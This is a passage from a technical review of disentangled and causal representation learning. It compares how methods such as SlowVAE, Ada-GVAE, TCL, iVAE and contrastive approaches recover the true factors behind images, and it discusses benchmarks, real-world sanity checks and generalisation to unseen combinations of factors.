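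The average MCC of 79.6 on KITTI Masks is hard to interpret because a model that recovered one of the three factors perfectly and mixed the other two equally would also score about 80. Klindt and colleagues show the separate correlations for one SlowVAE run: 95 for vertical position, 81 for horizontal position and 95 for area, with no mismatched pair above 10. That run did separate the factors, but its MCC of about 90 is well above the average, and nobody could have selected it without knowing the true factors.

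### Why Natural Sprites shows no gain

All three methods had an MCC of about 50 on Natural Sprites, partly because of the metric itself. Klindt and colleagues point out that the MCC here includes a category (shape) and an angle (orientation), neither of which is in KITTI Masks. Three of the four shapes (a square, a four-pointed star and a four-spoked figure) look the same after a quarter turn, but the orientation labels cover the full circle. If an encoder recovered everything visible and stored the angle within a quarter turn, that angle would have a correlation of only about 0.25 with the orientation label. The encoder's MCC could be at most about 85, and would be lower if it ordered the shapes differently from the labels.

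The models still score far below 85. SlowVAE's DCI disentanglement is also low on a version of Natural Sprites with the factors rounded to fixed steps, at 18.9 out of 100, compared with 65.4 on Laplace dSprites.

The design of the pairs suggests another reason. Shape and orientation never change within a pair, so a coordinate that mixes them doesn't change either, and SlowVAE's temporal term penalises it no more than a coordinate that encodes only one of them. The theorem doesn't cover these two factors because it assumes that every factor changes over time. SlowVAE has only the biases of an ordinary VAE to separate them.

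### Other image sets

Temporal sparse coding compares less favourably with Ada-GVAE on the other standard datasets. The table gives median DCI disentanglement scores, multiplied by 100. SmallNORB contains photographs of toys.

| Image set | β-VAE, single images | Ada-GVAE | SlowVAE, uniform pairs | SlowVAE, Laplace pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 18.6 | 47.9 | 50.0 | 65.5 |
| Cars3D | 22.5 | 54.0 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
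| SmallNORB | 28.0 | 33.8 | 28.8 | 42.7 |
| Shapes3D | 58.8 | 94.6 | 82.6 | 85.6 |
| MPI3D | 19.5 | 40.1 | 29.9 | 35.9 |

With uniform pairs, SlowVAE beat Ada-GVAE only on dSprites. The β-VAE and Ada-GVAE figures come from the study that introduced Ada-GVAE, and the conditions there favoured Ada-GVAE. The study used settings chosen separately for each image set and seed, and its code forced about half of the pairs to differ in a single factor, which makes the factors easier to separate. Even so, the table does not support a general claim that SlowVAE is better. It does show that pairs help, since SlowVAE scored well above the single-image β-VAE on four of the five image sets even with uniform pairs.

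### Is the sparse prior responsible?

According to the theorem, a model that assumes normally distributed changes (α = 2) cannot single out the true axes. To test this, Klindt and colleagues replaced SlowVAE's Laplace prior for the second frame with the encoder's own normal distribution for the first frame. Even with the best of six values of the weight γ, ranging from 1 to 16, the MCC fell from 69.8 to 52.0 on Laplace dSprites and from 49.1 to 35.2 on Natural Sprites. On KITTI Masks it fell much less, from 66.1 to 63.1 at 0.05 seconds and from 79.6 to 78.2 at 0.15 seconds.

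On the only dataset made of real outlines, a squared penalty did almost as well at the longer gap. But the squared penalty changed more than the shape of the prior. It divides each squared change by the encoder's variance for the first frame, so the network can reduce the penalty by adding noise to its codes, whereas SlowVAE's λ fixes the expected size of the changes in advance.

*Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (2021), which shares several authors with the SlowVAE paper, contains a cleaner comparison. Its models have no decoder and learn to give neighbouring frames similar codes and unrelated frames different ones. Measuring the distance between codes by absolute differences corresponds to a Laplace prior, and by squared differences to a normal prior. The table shows the MCC on KITTI Masks.

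| Model | 0.05 s | 0.15 s |
|---|---|---|
| SlowVAE | 66.1 | 79.6 |
| SlowVAE with squared penalty, best γ | 63.1 | 78.2 |
| Contrastive, absolute distance | 77.1 | 79.4 |
| Contrastive, squared distance | 58.3 | 60.2 |

Switching to the squared distance lowered the contrastive model's score by about 19 points at both gaps. *Towards a Unified Framework of Contrastive Learning for Disentangled Representations* (2023) repeated the comparison at 0.05 seconds with five contrastive losses. Scores ranged from 71.5 to 77.7 with the Laplace assumption and from 58.3 to 69.2 with the normal one. This is good evidence that sparsity helps on real outlines too. The effect may be harder to detect in SlowVAE because SlowVAE, like an ordinary VAE, already favours coordinates with orthogonal effects on the image.

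In these papers, the best MCC on KITTI Masks rose from SlowVAE's 66.1 to 77.7 at 0.05 seconds. It hardly changed at 0.15 seconds, where the best contrastive model reached 80.9. Both papers give the same SlowVAE figures as the original, including the standard deviations, so they are probably copies, not independent replications. *Learning Interpretable Low-dimensional Representation via Physical Symmetry* (2023) also used KITTI Masks but judged models by the error of a linear projection, which is not comparable with an MCC.

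### Why a longer gap between frames helps

Tripling the gap between frames raised SlowVAE's MCC by 13.5 points. When Klindt and colleagues lengthened the gap further, the score rose at first and then levelled off. They suggest that frames further apart are more varied and so contain more information. The changes between such frames also come closer to the Laplace distribution that SlowVAE assumes.

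*Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* attributes the low score at 0.05 seconds to SlowVAE's decoder, which may be too limited when the two frames are nearly identical. The encoder's noise could also explain the low score, because changes smaller than the noise provide almost no information about the axes. The contrastive model has neither a decoder nor this noise, and its score rose by only 2.3 points with the longer gap. This small rise is consistent with both explanations, and the published results do not distinguish between them.

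### Factors that change together

To test how much the dependence between position and size in real videos matters, Klindt and colleagues shuffled the changes in Natural Sprites. For example, they might combine the horizontal movement from one clip with the vertical movement from another. Shuffling keeps each factor's changes sparse but removes the dependence between factors.

SlowVAE's MCC was 52.9 on the shuffled pairs and 49.1 on the originals, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance with ten seeds each. On the version with rounded factors, the original pairs instead scored higher on six of seven measures, three of them significantly. Dependence is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the low scores on Natural Sprites, though the experiment cannot rule out a moderate effect.

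Yao, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Temporally Causal Latent Processes from General Temporal Data*, allowed factors to influence one another over time. In the linear version of their model, LEAP, the factors at one moment are

z′ = Bz + ε,

where B is a matrix and ε is sparse noise, independent for each factor. If B is the identity matrix, so that each factor simply keeps its value apart from the noise, this is SlowVAE's model of change. Yao and colleagues proved that the factors are identifiable for other invertible matrices B as well. On artificial data with eight factors that influenced one another, LEAP reached an MCC of about 98 and a β-VAE about 50. SlowVAE also failed to recover the factors.

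On KITTI Masks, Yao and colleagues describe LEAP's advantage over SlowVAE as relatively small. They attribute this to LEAP's learned matrix B being almost diagonal, which means that each factor depended mainly on its own past.

This is consistent with the dependence that Klindt and colleagues measured. A diagonal B means that a pedestrian's earlier position does not help to predict their later size, but position and size can still change together in the same step. LEAP assumes that there is no such same-step dependence, and it recovered the factors clearly less well on artificial data that contained it. KITTI Masks is therefore a weak test of whether modelling influences over time helps, and LEAP does not solve the problem of factors that change at the same moment.

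### Where the data break the other assumptions

When data come close to the theorem's assumptions, recovery can be nearly complete. Klindt and colleagues generated 20 factors, each equal to 0.7 times its previous value plus Laplace noise, and mixed them with networks of one to five layers. The average correlation for SlowFlow, the normalizing-flow version of their method, fell only from 0.997 to 0.975 as the mixing networks got deeper, while PCL's fell from 0.998 to 0.902. Images depart from the assumptions in more ways than these synthetic data do.

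If a car hides a pedestrian, many positions of the pedestrian produce the same image, so no encoder can recover the true position from that image alone. KITTI Masks largely avoids this problem because it shows one person at a time and leaves out silhouettes of fewer than 30 pixels. Its labels also give the area and position of the visible silhouette rather than of the whole person. When someone steps partly behind a car, both labels change, and an encoder can score well by following the silhouette. The results are therefore little evidence of how well an encoder can recover the position of a partly hidden object.

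The theorem describes factors that vary continuously, but shape category is discrete. In the Laplace version of dSprites, the shape can change within a pair of images, for example from a heart to an ellipse. In real videos, an object nearly always keeps its category, so changes between frames provide little evidence about it.

A full circle of angles needs two coordinates, such as a sine and a cosine. Klindt and colleagues found such circular codes for dSprites and Cars3D. These codes can preserve the angle, but they are not the one-to-one match that the theorem guarantees.

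The theorem matches each latent coordinate with one factor, but in practice nobody knows how many factors there are, and the models have more coordinates than factors. To compute the MCC, Klindt and colleagues added columns of random noise to the true factors until there were as many columns as coordinates, then averaged over the true factors only. A spare coordinate can therefore mix position and size without lowering the score. This matters for shortcuts because a readout normally receives all the coordinates, including any mixtures.

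### When the slowest feature is the background

A preference for slow features can also lead a network to represent the wrong thing. Sobal and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, studied joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which predict the representation of the next frame instead of its pixels. To stop a JEPA from giving every image the same code, training adds a requirement, for example that each coordinate must vary across the examples in a batch.

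The videos showed a dot moving over a noisy background, and the network also received the dot's movement at each step. After the network had trained on a million sequences, a linear readout could find the dot when the background changed in every frame. When the background stayed fixed within each video and differed only between videos, the readout did poorly, even with settings tuned for each noise level.

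Sobal and colleagues explain the failure with an encoder that copies the background noise and ignores the dot:

1. The background is the same in the next frame, so the prediction error is zero.
2. It differs between videos, so the coordinates vary enough across the batch.
3. The noise values are independent, so the coordinates are uncorrelated.

This encoder minimises every part of the loss and contains no information about the dot.

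Models trained to reconstruct the image performed well with fixed noise up to 1.5 times the brightness setting that matched the dot. SlowVAE also reconstructs its images, which should give it some protection, but perhaps not enough. Its temporal penalty is much larger for a coordinate that changes than for one that stays the same, so if a moving object covers only a few pixels, leaving it out of the code could give a lower loss than representing it. Natural Sprites and KITTI Masks have plain backgrounds, so they do not test for this.

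The preference for slowly changing features could also preserve a shortcut. In a clip of a grazing cow, the cow moves, but the meadow and the animal's identity as a cow both stay the same, so slowness doesn't favor encoding that identity over the grass.

*Contrast encodes inductive bias* (2026) later found a similar failure in two contrastive predictive architectures, on simulated and experimental data. *Predictive Closure* (2026) refines the explanation, arguing that these networks favour features that are easy to predict from the others they encode. A background is perfectly predictable if it stays fixed, but not if it changes at random. Whether a feature counts as slow therefore depends on the time between frames. The paper also cites a 2026 experiment by Pendharkar in which the randomly changing feature determined which action earned a reward, but a readout could barely recover that feature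 from the representation.

Sobal and colleagues suggested using differences between frames as input, which removes a static background but also discards any useful information in it. *H-JEPA* (2026) points out that their argument shows only that a network can reach zero loss by copying the background, not that training favors this solution. It gives a stronger version of the argument and adds a loss term that requires the network to infer, from two successive codes, which action took place between them, a task that a static background does not help with. The method needs a record of actions, which ordinary videos of animals do not have. Sobal and colleagues had found that training on this task alone captured the object under control but missed other moving dots.

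## Other training signals that can single out the factors

SlowVAE gets its extra information from how factors change between video frames. Other methods use labels, pairs of images that share some factors, or experiments that change one factor at a time. In each case, the learner observes something that a mixed set of factors could not reproduce. The methods differ in the conditions the data must meet and in how much mixing remains.

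### Pairs that share some factors

*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) introduced Ada-GVAE, which learns from pairs of images in which some factors keep their value and the others take new random values. Nobody has to record which factors changed.

Their theorem assumes independent, continuous factors and a smooth, invertible generator. The number of changing factors, k, must be known and the same for every pair. For every factor, there must also be some chance that it is the only one that stays fixed in both of two randomly chosen pairs. For example, if one pair keeps position and size fixed and another keeps position and colour fixed, position is the only factor fixed in both. If position and size always stay fixed together or change together, the pairs provide no way to separate them. Under these conditions, every model that reproduces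 the distribution of pairs recovers the true factors, up to reordering and stretching.

The rotated coordinates u₁ and u₂ from the earlier example show why this works. Changing only the square's position changes one true factor but both rotated coordinates. Explaining the change with u₁ and u₂ would therefore require k = 2, but the model fixes k at 1. The size of the change doesn't matter, unlike in the theorem on sparse transitions, but the shared factors must stay exactly the same, which is rare in real video.

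Ada-GVAE itself does not need to know k. For each pair, training works as follows:

1. The encoder gives every latent coordinate a normal distribution for each of the two images.
2. For each coordinate i, the method computes the KL divergence δᵢ between its two distributions.
3. It sets a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest δᵢ.
4. Wherever δᵢ is below the threshold, it replaces both distributions with their average.
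5. The decoder reconstructs both images, and the loss is that of a β-VAE.

After step 4, each averaged coordinate has the same distribution for both images, so only the remaining coordinates can encode differences between the images.

The threshold is crude. If the encoder's noise has the same standard deviation σ for both images, δᵢ is the squared change in the mean divided by 2σ². If σ = 0.1 and three coordinates change by 1, 0.6 and 0, their divergences are 50, 18 and 0. The threshold is then 25, so the method averages away the real change of 0.6. This example contradicts Locatello and colleagues' remark that the rule always finds the correct k if the encoder is disentangled. When one coordinate stays fixed, the rule misses every change smaller than about 71% of the largest.

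The method still worked well in tests, especially when few factors changed. The reconstruction loss on pairs was also related to disentanglement, which made it possible to choose good runs without labels. For VAEs trained on single images, no label-free measure had done this reliably. Knowing exactly which factor had changed generally improved results on images of a robotic arm, but incomplete knowledge made them worse. All the pairs came from standard image sets with known factors, so the tests do not show how often natural pairs meet the assumptions.

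### Time segments and other side variables

*Time-contrastive learning* (TCL) uses changes in a recording's statistics over time. *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* (Hyvärinen and Morioka, 2016) cuts a recording into segments and trains a network to guess which segment each data point comes from. This classification is only a means of learning the representation, which is the network's last hidden layer. Linear ICA then unmixes that layer.

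To see why guessing the segment helps, suppose that position z₁ and size z₂ are independent and normal with mean 0. In segment 1, both have a standard deviation of 1. In segment 2 the standard deviation of position is 2, and in segment 3 that of size is 2. If the segments are equally long, the ideal classifier has these log-odds:

- segment 2 against segment 1: 0.375·z₁² − 0.69
- segment 3 against segment 1: 0.375·z₂² − 0.69

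The generator cancels out of the log-odds because it is the same in every segment. The classifier computes the log-odds as weighted sums of the last hidden layer, so that layer must contain z₁² and z₂², up to a linear mix. Linear ICA can undo the mix because the squares are independent and not Gaussian. If both standard deviations doubled in the same segment, the log-odds would depend only on z₁² + z₂², which any rotation of (z₁, z₂) preserves.

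In general, the factors' distributions must vary separately enough across segments. With one varying parameter per factor, separating n factors requires at least n + 1 segments. The full procedure recovers a function of each factor, such as its square or absolute value. Hyvärinen and Morioka prove that the sign can also be recovered for distributions like those in the example, but warn that doing so may be very difficult in practice.

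*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) replaces the segment number with any observed side variable u, as long as the factors are independent once u is known. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) describes the training, in which a classifier receives an observation with a value of u and has to tell true pairs from mismatched ones. Permutation-contrastive learning (PCL), one of the methods compared with SlowVAE on the pedestrian silhouettes, uses the previous moment as u. Like SlowVAE, PCL can't separate the factors if their changes are normally distributed and occur at equal rates.

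*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) builds the side variable u into a variational autoencoder, called *iVAE* (identifiable VAE). An ordinary VAE uses the same prior for every image. The iVAE prior depends on u, so a lookup table or small network supplies, for example, a separate mean and variance for each coordinate and each value of u. The KL term then compares q(z|x, u) with p(z|u), and the rest of the training is unchanged. The generator must be injective, but the images may contain added noise that does not depend on the factors.

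How well iVAE can recover the factors depends on how the auxiliary variable u affects them. If u shifts only their means, the log-odds between two values of u are weighted sums of the factors, and iVAE can recover the factors only up to an unknown linear mix. If u also changes their variances, the log-odds include the factors' squares as well, as in TCL. Khemakhem and colleagues state that if we exclude the families in which roughly only the mean varies, the factors can often be recovered up to reordering and a separate transformation of each one.

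iVAE's encoder needs u as well as the image, which is a practical drawback. *Causal Representation Learning with Instantaneous and Lagged Relations via Nonstationarity* (2026) leaves iVAE out of its real-data forecasting tests for this reason. On the paper's synthetic data, iVAE reached MCCs of 0.23 and 0.37 (out of 1), against about 0.95 for the new method. The new method models influences among the factors, within a moment and over time, whereas iVAE assumes the factors are independent given u.

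### Contrastive views and class labels

Zimmermann and colleagues proved in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* that contrastive learning on pairs of related images can recover the factors up to a rotation or reflection. The basic theorem assumes that the factors are spread evenly over a sphere and that the probability of a partner image depends only on the distance between its factors and the original's. The best encoder must preserve these distances, so its output can differ from the true factors only by a rotation or reflection. If the probability depends instead on the sum of the absolute changes in the factors, only their order and signs remain undetermined, as in the theorem on sparse transitions.

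The partner is usually the same photograph after random cropping or recolouring. These edits change position and colour much more than the kind of object, so they are unlikely to affect all factors equally. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, point out that nobody can check whether the effects are equal without access to the true factors.

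Ordinary classification can have a similar guarantee. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, by Reizinger and colleagues (2025), proves that a classifier can learn the factors up to a linear mix. It assumes that the examples of each class cluster around a centre in the space of factors. Suppose that the factors lie on a sphere and the density for class c is proportional to exp(κ v_c·z), where v_c is the centre and κ sets how tight the cluster is. For equally common classes, the log-odds between a and b are

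κ(v_a − v_b)·z.

As in TCL, the last hidden layer has to supply these quantities, so it contains the factors only in directions where the class centres differ. With C classes, there are at most C − 1 such directions.

This guarantee is compatible with the many classifiers that rely on shortcuts, as the cow example shows. With two classes, there is only one direction between the class centres. If one class consists of cows on grass and the other has neither, the centres differ in both factors, and the network needs to learn only a weighted sum of cow and grass. Further classes, such as sheep on grass and camels on sand, would add directions and might make cow and grass separable. Even then, the guarantee allows a linear mix of the factors, so a linear readout could extract the cow factor, but no single coordinate would have to track it. Nelson and colleagues note that Reizinger and colleagues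 could read concepts linearly from a model trained on photographs, but did not clearly show disentanglement.

### Interventions

*Causal representation learning* tries to recover both the factors and how they influence one another. Many of its methods need data from *interventions*, which change one factor's mechanism and leave the others unchanged. Suppose a red lamp partly controls a green one. Raising the red lamp's setting also raises the green lamp's on average, but intervening on the green lamp doesn't affect the red one. With data from normal operation and from interventions on each lamp, a learner can look for coordinates in which each intervention changes a single mechanism.

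Contrastive CRL (Buchholz et al., 2023) trains a network to distinguish data collected under each intervention from observational data. It assumes that the factors influence each other linearly, with normally distributed noise, and that there is one intervention for each factor. The generator may be nonlinear, but the basic theorem requires it to be deterministic. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Gu, 2026) summarises the results for continuous factors in general. Methods can typically recover these factors only up to reordering and a separate invertible change of each one, and nothing stronger is possible without further structure or information. The paper also proves that binary factors can be easier to identify. If each observed variable depends on only a few of them, and further conditions hold, observational data alone can identify the factors up to relabelling.

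Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, object that the assumptions behind such guarantees can rarely be verified in practice. They ask what a learner can recover without side variables or interventions, from only the pattern of which factors affect which observed variables. If one group of variables depends on factors 1 and 2, and another on factors 2 and 3, their theorem separates the shared factor from the other two. To apply this, they use a penalty that favours few dependencies. But the theorem can't separate an object's position, size and colour when the observed variables are raw pixels and the object can move anywhere in the image. The theory counts a dependency if it occurs for any setting of the factors, so every pixel depends on all three, and all groups of pixels have the same factors.

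The table summarises the signals. "Stretching" means a separate invertible change of each factor.

| Method | What is observed | Main assumption | Use in training | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada-GVAE | Pairs sharing some factors | Shared factors are identical, in varied combinations | Average coordinates that barely differ | Order, stretching |
| TCL | Segment number | Factors' distributions vary separately | Guess the segment, then linear ICA | Order, stretching, often sign |
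| PCL | Previous moment | Factors are independent given the past | Tell true pairs of moments from mismatched ones | Order, stretching |
| iVAE | Side variable | Factors are independent given it, and more than their means vary | Make the prior depend on it | Order, stretching |
| Contrastive views | Related images | Partners vary equally in all directions | Match partners' codes | Rotation |
| Classification | Class labels | Classes cluster around varied centres | Cross-entropy | Linear mix |
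| Interventions | Data from experiments | One experiment per factor | Fit each as a change to one mechanism | Order, stretching |

### Agreement between runs and agreement with the truth

Researchers without access to the true factors can still train a model twice and compare the results. Nelson and colleagues distinguish two properties that such comparisons can confuse. A representation is *statistically identifiable* if separate training runs produce the same one, up to a simple transformation and a small error. It is *structurally identifiable* if it also matches the factors that generated the data. Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability, but the converse does not hold. For example, a method that always mixed position and size at the same angle would produce the same entangled representation in every run.

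Their main theorem concerns agreement between runs, and it needs few assumptions about the data. Consider an autoencoder whose decoder preserves distances. The codes of two images must then be exactly as far apart as their reconstructions. If two training runs produce the same reconstructions, the distances between codes are also the same in both, so the codes can differ only by a rotation, a reflection and a shift. Real decoders distort distances somewhat. If they stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, the possible error is proportional to

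√(2L + L²).

The bound tightens slowly, since reducing L from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers this quantity only from 0.46 to 0.14. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to test in a real model.

Linear ICA was designed to resolve rotational ambiguity. Nelson and colleagues therefore take a trained model, decorrelate its latent coordinates, scale them to equal variance, and then rotate them with ICA. This requires no labels or retraining. The result matches the true factors only if those factors are independent and non-Gaussian, the true generator roughly preserves distances, and the autoencoder reconstructs the data perfectly.

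In practice, ICA resolves only part of the difference between runs. Nelson and colleagues compared ICA with the best rotation they could find using matched examples from both models in a pair. For two copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model, the mismatch was 0.219 after just reordering the coordinates and 0.150 after the best rotation. ICA, which used no matched examples, lowered it to 0.202, achieving 25% of the best rotation's improvement. It achieved 40% for a pair of image classifiers and up to 59% for masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of images.

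Modularity measures the degree to which each coordinate encodes one factor. On image sets with known factors, ICA raised an ordinary autoencoder's average modularity score from 0.39 to 0.65, compared with 0.59 for a β-VAE and 0.58 for a β-TCVAE. These are best-case figures because the settings were chosen using the true factors. On MPI3D, the set with real images of a robotic arm, the autoencoder with ICA scored 0.44, below the β-TCVAE's 0.51.

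### Separating biology from batch effects

Nelson and colleagues also tested the method on microscope images of cells, where shortcuts are a practical problem. Biologists switch off or alter a gene, stain the cells and photograph them. The images also vary with the microscope, the laboratory and the plate that holds the cells. These *batch effects* can hide the biological change or be mistaken for it.

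The model was OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder trained on such images. Nelson and colleagues left the model unchanged and trained a classifier on its representation to tell altered cells from untreated ones. They trained the classifier on 80% of the plates and tested it on the rest, so it had to work on batches it had not seen. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random altered sample gets a higher score than a random untreated one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The first column of figures below is the unweighted average of their results over six genes. The second column shows how much better the 25% most useful coordinates predict the alteration than the remaining 75% do.

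| Representation | Average AUROC | Advantage of the top 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.690 | 16% |
| Decorrelated and rescaled | 0.717 | 33% |
| Then rotated with ICA | 0.733 | 39% |
| Then rotated at random | 0.703 | 29% |

The random rotation is the most informative control because it contains exactly the same information as the ICA version. The classifier uses decision trees, which split on one coordinate at a time and so benefit when a coordinate tracks something relevant. ICA did better than the random rotation for all six genes. This is good evidence that the choice of axes helps on new batches, which is a form of the transfer that disentanglement is meant to provide.

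The gain is modest, however, and nearly two thirds of it came from decorrelating and rescaling alone. For the gene PLK1, which was already the easiest to detect, the full recipe raised AUROC only from 0.803 to 0.815. Nobody knows the true biological factors in these images, so the experiment can test whether the representation is useful but not whether its coordinates match those factors.

### A real system with known factors

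*Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) describes a test with known factors. The apparatus is a closed tunnel with a lamp at one end and a camera at the other. Between them are two polarisers, rotatable filters that together block more or less light depending on the angle between them. A computer controls five inputs, which are the factors to recover: the brightness of the lamp's red, green and blue lights and the angles θ₁ and θ₂ of the polarisers. Sensors also record light intensity, the lamp's electric current and the two angles.

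The physics is simple. The colours of the image depend almost linearly on the lamp settings until the camera is overexposed. The polarisers scale the brightness by roughly

cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) + β₀,

where β₀ is a small constant for the light that always gets through. This formula depends only on the difference between the angles, but reflections from the frames form a halo that reveals each angle separately. A small network trained with the true inputs as labels predicted them from new images with an R² of 0.976 on one dataset and 0.914 on another. The images therefore contain the information.

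Gamella and colleagues tested one method from each of three families. They chose the lamp settings and angles to satisfy each method's assumptions about the factors, so the real optics were the main untested part. They used the original code where possible, consulted the developers of two of the methods, and searched over the methods' settings. They also first checked that each method worked on data like that in its original paper.

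**Contrastive CRL** received 60,000 images, 10,000 from normal operation and 10,000 from each of five experiments that shifted one input. **CITRIS**, a method for sequences, received 80,000 training images from a process in which interventions often set one input to a random value, along with a record of which input each intervention set. **Multiview CRL** received different measurements of the same events and was trained to find the factors they share. For example, the camera and the first light sensors share the three colours, while the camera and an angle sensor share one angle.

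To test whether the real optics caused any failures, Gamella and colleagues repeated the tests on synthetic data from a noiseless simulator, which took the same inputs and produced similar images and sensor readings. The table shows averages over five runs, and the maximum for each score is 1.

| Method and score | Real data | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive CRL, MCC | 0.285 | 0.891 |
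| CITRIS, R² for the matching factor | 0.092 | 0.120 |
| CITRIS, highest R² for a wrong factor | 0.620 | 0.636 |

Contrastive CRL recovered most of the structure from synthetic images and almost none from real ones. Its estimates of how the factors influence one another had an average of 7.6 errors on real images, compared with 2 on synthetic ones, and differed greatly between runs. CITRIS failed on both kinds of data. It may have been at some disadvantage, because Gamella and colleagues left out a step from the original work that uses the true factors to choose the best model, as they considered access to those factors unrealistic.

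Multiview CRL recovered the three colours from the camera and light sensors, but it did not recover the polariser angles on either real or synthetic data, even though the angle sensors report them almost directly. The encoder for those sensors had learned to pass the angles on, but the image encoder had not learned to find them. The same image encoder reached an R² of 0.993 for the angles when trained with labels, so it could represent them, and the training signal or the way training used it was inadequate.

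### Which assumptions failed

Most of the theorems assume that an image is a fixed function of its factors, x = g(z). In the tunnel, the same inputs produce slightly different images each time, because the lamp flickers 2,000 times a second and the camera adds noise. Some theorems, including iVAE's, allow noise that is added to the image and does not depend on the factors. But the polarisers change the strength of the noise that reaches the camera, so this weaker assumption fails too. Gamella and colleagues conclude that Contrastive CRL is highly sensitive to noise, perhaps because it has to detect the small statistical changes that each intervention causes.

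Injectivity is a less convincing explanation. Multiview CRL succeeded only on the light sensors, which violate injectivity because different lamp settings can give similar readings, and it failed on the angle sensors, which satisfy it. In an erratum published after discussions with Locatello and colleagues, Gamella and colleagues clarified that the camera images are injective and corrected a statement about the R² score for Multiview CRL.

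The failures of CITRIS and Multiview CRL on synthetic data point to a different problem, which is that a theorem describes the best solution with unlimited data, and training may not find it. Gamella and colleagues could not rule out that other network designs or more data would have helped. Their experiment also tests only the step from factors to observations, because they chose the relations among the factors. Failure in such a simple system is a bad sign for harder ones, but success would not have shown that a method works elsewhere.

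### More realistic scenes

Two later papers use the tunnel data but don't try to recover the inputs from the images. *CIDER-FM* (2026) estimates causal effects from the sensor readings, and *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) uses the images to study adaptation to new conditions.

Researchers still depend on simulation to study recovery in complicated scenes. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) does so because true factors are difficult to annotate in real data. It uses rendered images and videos from *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025). The scenes include falling objects, robots and traffic, and the number of factors ranges from 3 to more than 100. Chen and colleagues tested existing methods on them without making the data fit the methods' assumptions, which is the situation someone with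 a new dataset would face. The table gives averages over three simple physical scenes, such as a cylinder compressing a spring.

| Method | MCC | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the true factors | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sufficient Change (uses several domains) | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multiview | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism Sparsity | 0.26 | 0.32 |

Three of the unsupervised methods kept most of the information about the factors but did not give each factor its own coordinate. For the contrastive and multiview methods, this is consistent with the theory, which guarantees recovery only of groups of factors. Sufficient Change is supposed to separate individual factors, but it needs more than the four domains available. Its MCC clearly improved when Chen and colleagues generated a new version of the spring scene with enough domains. Incorrect domain labels did more damage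 than too few domains.

On videos of falling objects and robots, all five methods had an MCC between 0.17 and 0.25. TCL scored 0.17 and 0.22, and iVAE scored 0.19 on both. Their R² values were between 0.49 and 0.62, so much of the information was missing as well. Chen and colleagues suggest that the small size of the falling objects made their motion harder to capture. Their scenes lack the natural sensor noise that Gamella and colleagues blame for the failure of Contrastive CRL on the optical tunnel.

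## Generalisation to unseen values and combinations of factors

Almost all the recovery scores so far come from test images with the same distribution as the training images, but shortcuts cause errors when that distribution changes. An encoder can help prevent these errors only if it still recovers the factors from images with sizes, positions or combinations that were missing from its training images.

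Identifiability theorems do not guarantee generalisation to unseen factor values, because they only compare models that reproduce the distribution of the training data. Suppose a square's horizontal position can range from 0 to 1 but is below 0.5 in every training image. One encoder returns the correct position for every image. Another gives the same outputs for squares on the left, but returns 0.3 for every square on the right. The two encoders agree on every training image, so any guarantee that holds for one on the training range also holds for the other. Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) make the same point about the methods they tested, including SlowVAE, in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*.

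Even under the theorem on orthogonal effects, a network that fits the training range almost perfectly can be badly wrong a short distance outside it. Two of the theorem's real-analytic generators that match exactly on the training range match everywhere, but a trained network is only approximately right. Suppose its error is 0.001 times the tenth Chebyshev polynomial, a standard oscillating polynomial. Between −1 and 1 the error never exceeds 0.001, but at 1.5 it is 7.6.

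### Composition, interpolation and extrapolation

Schott and colleagues divided four image sets into training and test images in three systematic ways, and compared the results with a random split.

- In the composition split, the training images contain every value of every factor but lack many combinations. The robotic arm in MPI3D has two axes with 40 positions each. In every training image, at least one axis is in its first six positions. In every test image, both are beyond them.
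- In the interpolation split, the training images lack some values in the middle of a range. On dSprites, for example, they skip seven of the 32 horizontal positions, spaced several steps apart.
- In the extrapolation split, the training images lack one end of a range, such as the last seven horizontal positions on dSprites.

The gaps affect several factors at once, so only about 30% of the images remain for training. For extrapolation on dSprites, the training images cover 4 of 6 sizes, 32 of 40 rotations and 25 of 32 positions along each axis. Multiplying these fractions gives 32.6%.

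The composition split is harder than its name suggests. On MPI3D, the training positions form an L along two edges of a square and the test positions fill the remaining 72% of the area, so a model cannot generalise by interpolating between nearby training examples.

### Seventeen approaches on the same splits

The study covered more than 2,000 models trained with 17 approaches. Four were disentanglement methods (β-VAE, Ada-GVAE, SlowVAE and PCL), each followed by a readout that learned to predict the factors from labelled images. Ten trained a network from scratch on labelled images, and three started from networks already trained on ImageNet photographs.

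The image sets were dSprites, Shapes3D, the real images of MPI3D, and CelebGlow, a new set of 216,000 artificial faces that vary in smile, age and hair colour. The score is R², calculated using each factor's variance in the full dataset, so it is negative when the mean squared error exceeds that variance. The table shows R² multiplied by 100 for SlowVAE and a plain convolutional network (CNN).

| Image set | Model | Random | Composition | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
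|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | SlowVAE | 86.7 | 20.7 | 82.8 | 66.7 |
| dSprites | CNN | 82.3 | 33.1 | 83.1 | 57.7 |
| Shapes3D | SlowVAE | 99.8 | 97.2 | 87.4 | 32.8 |
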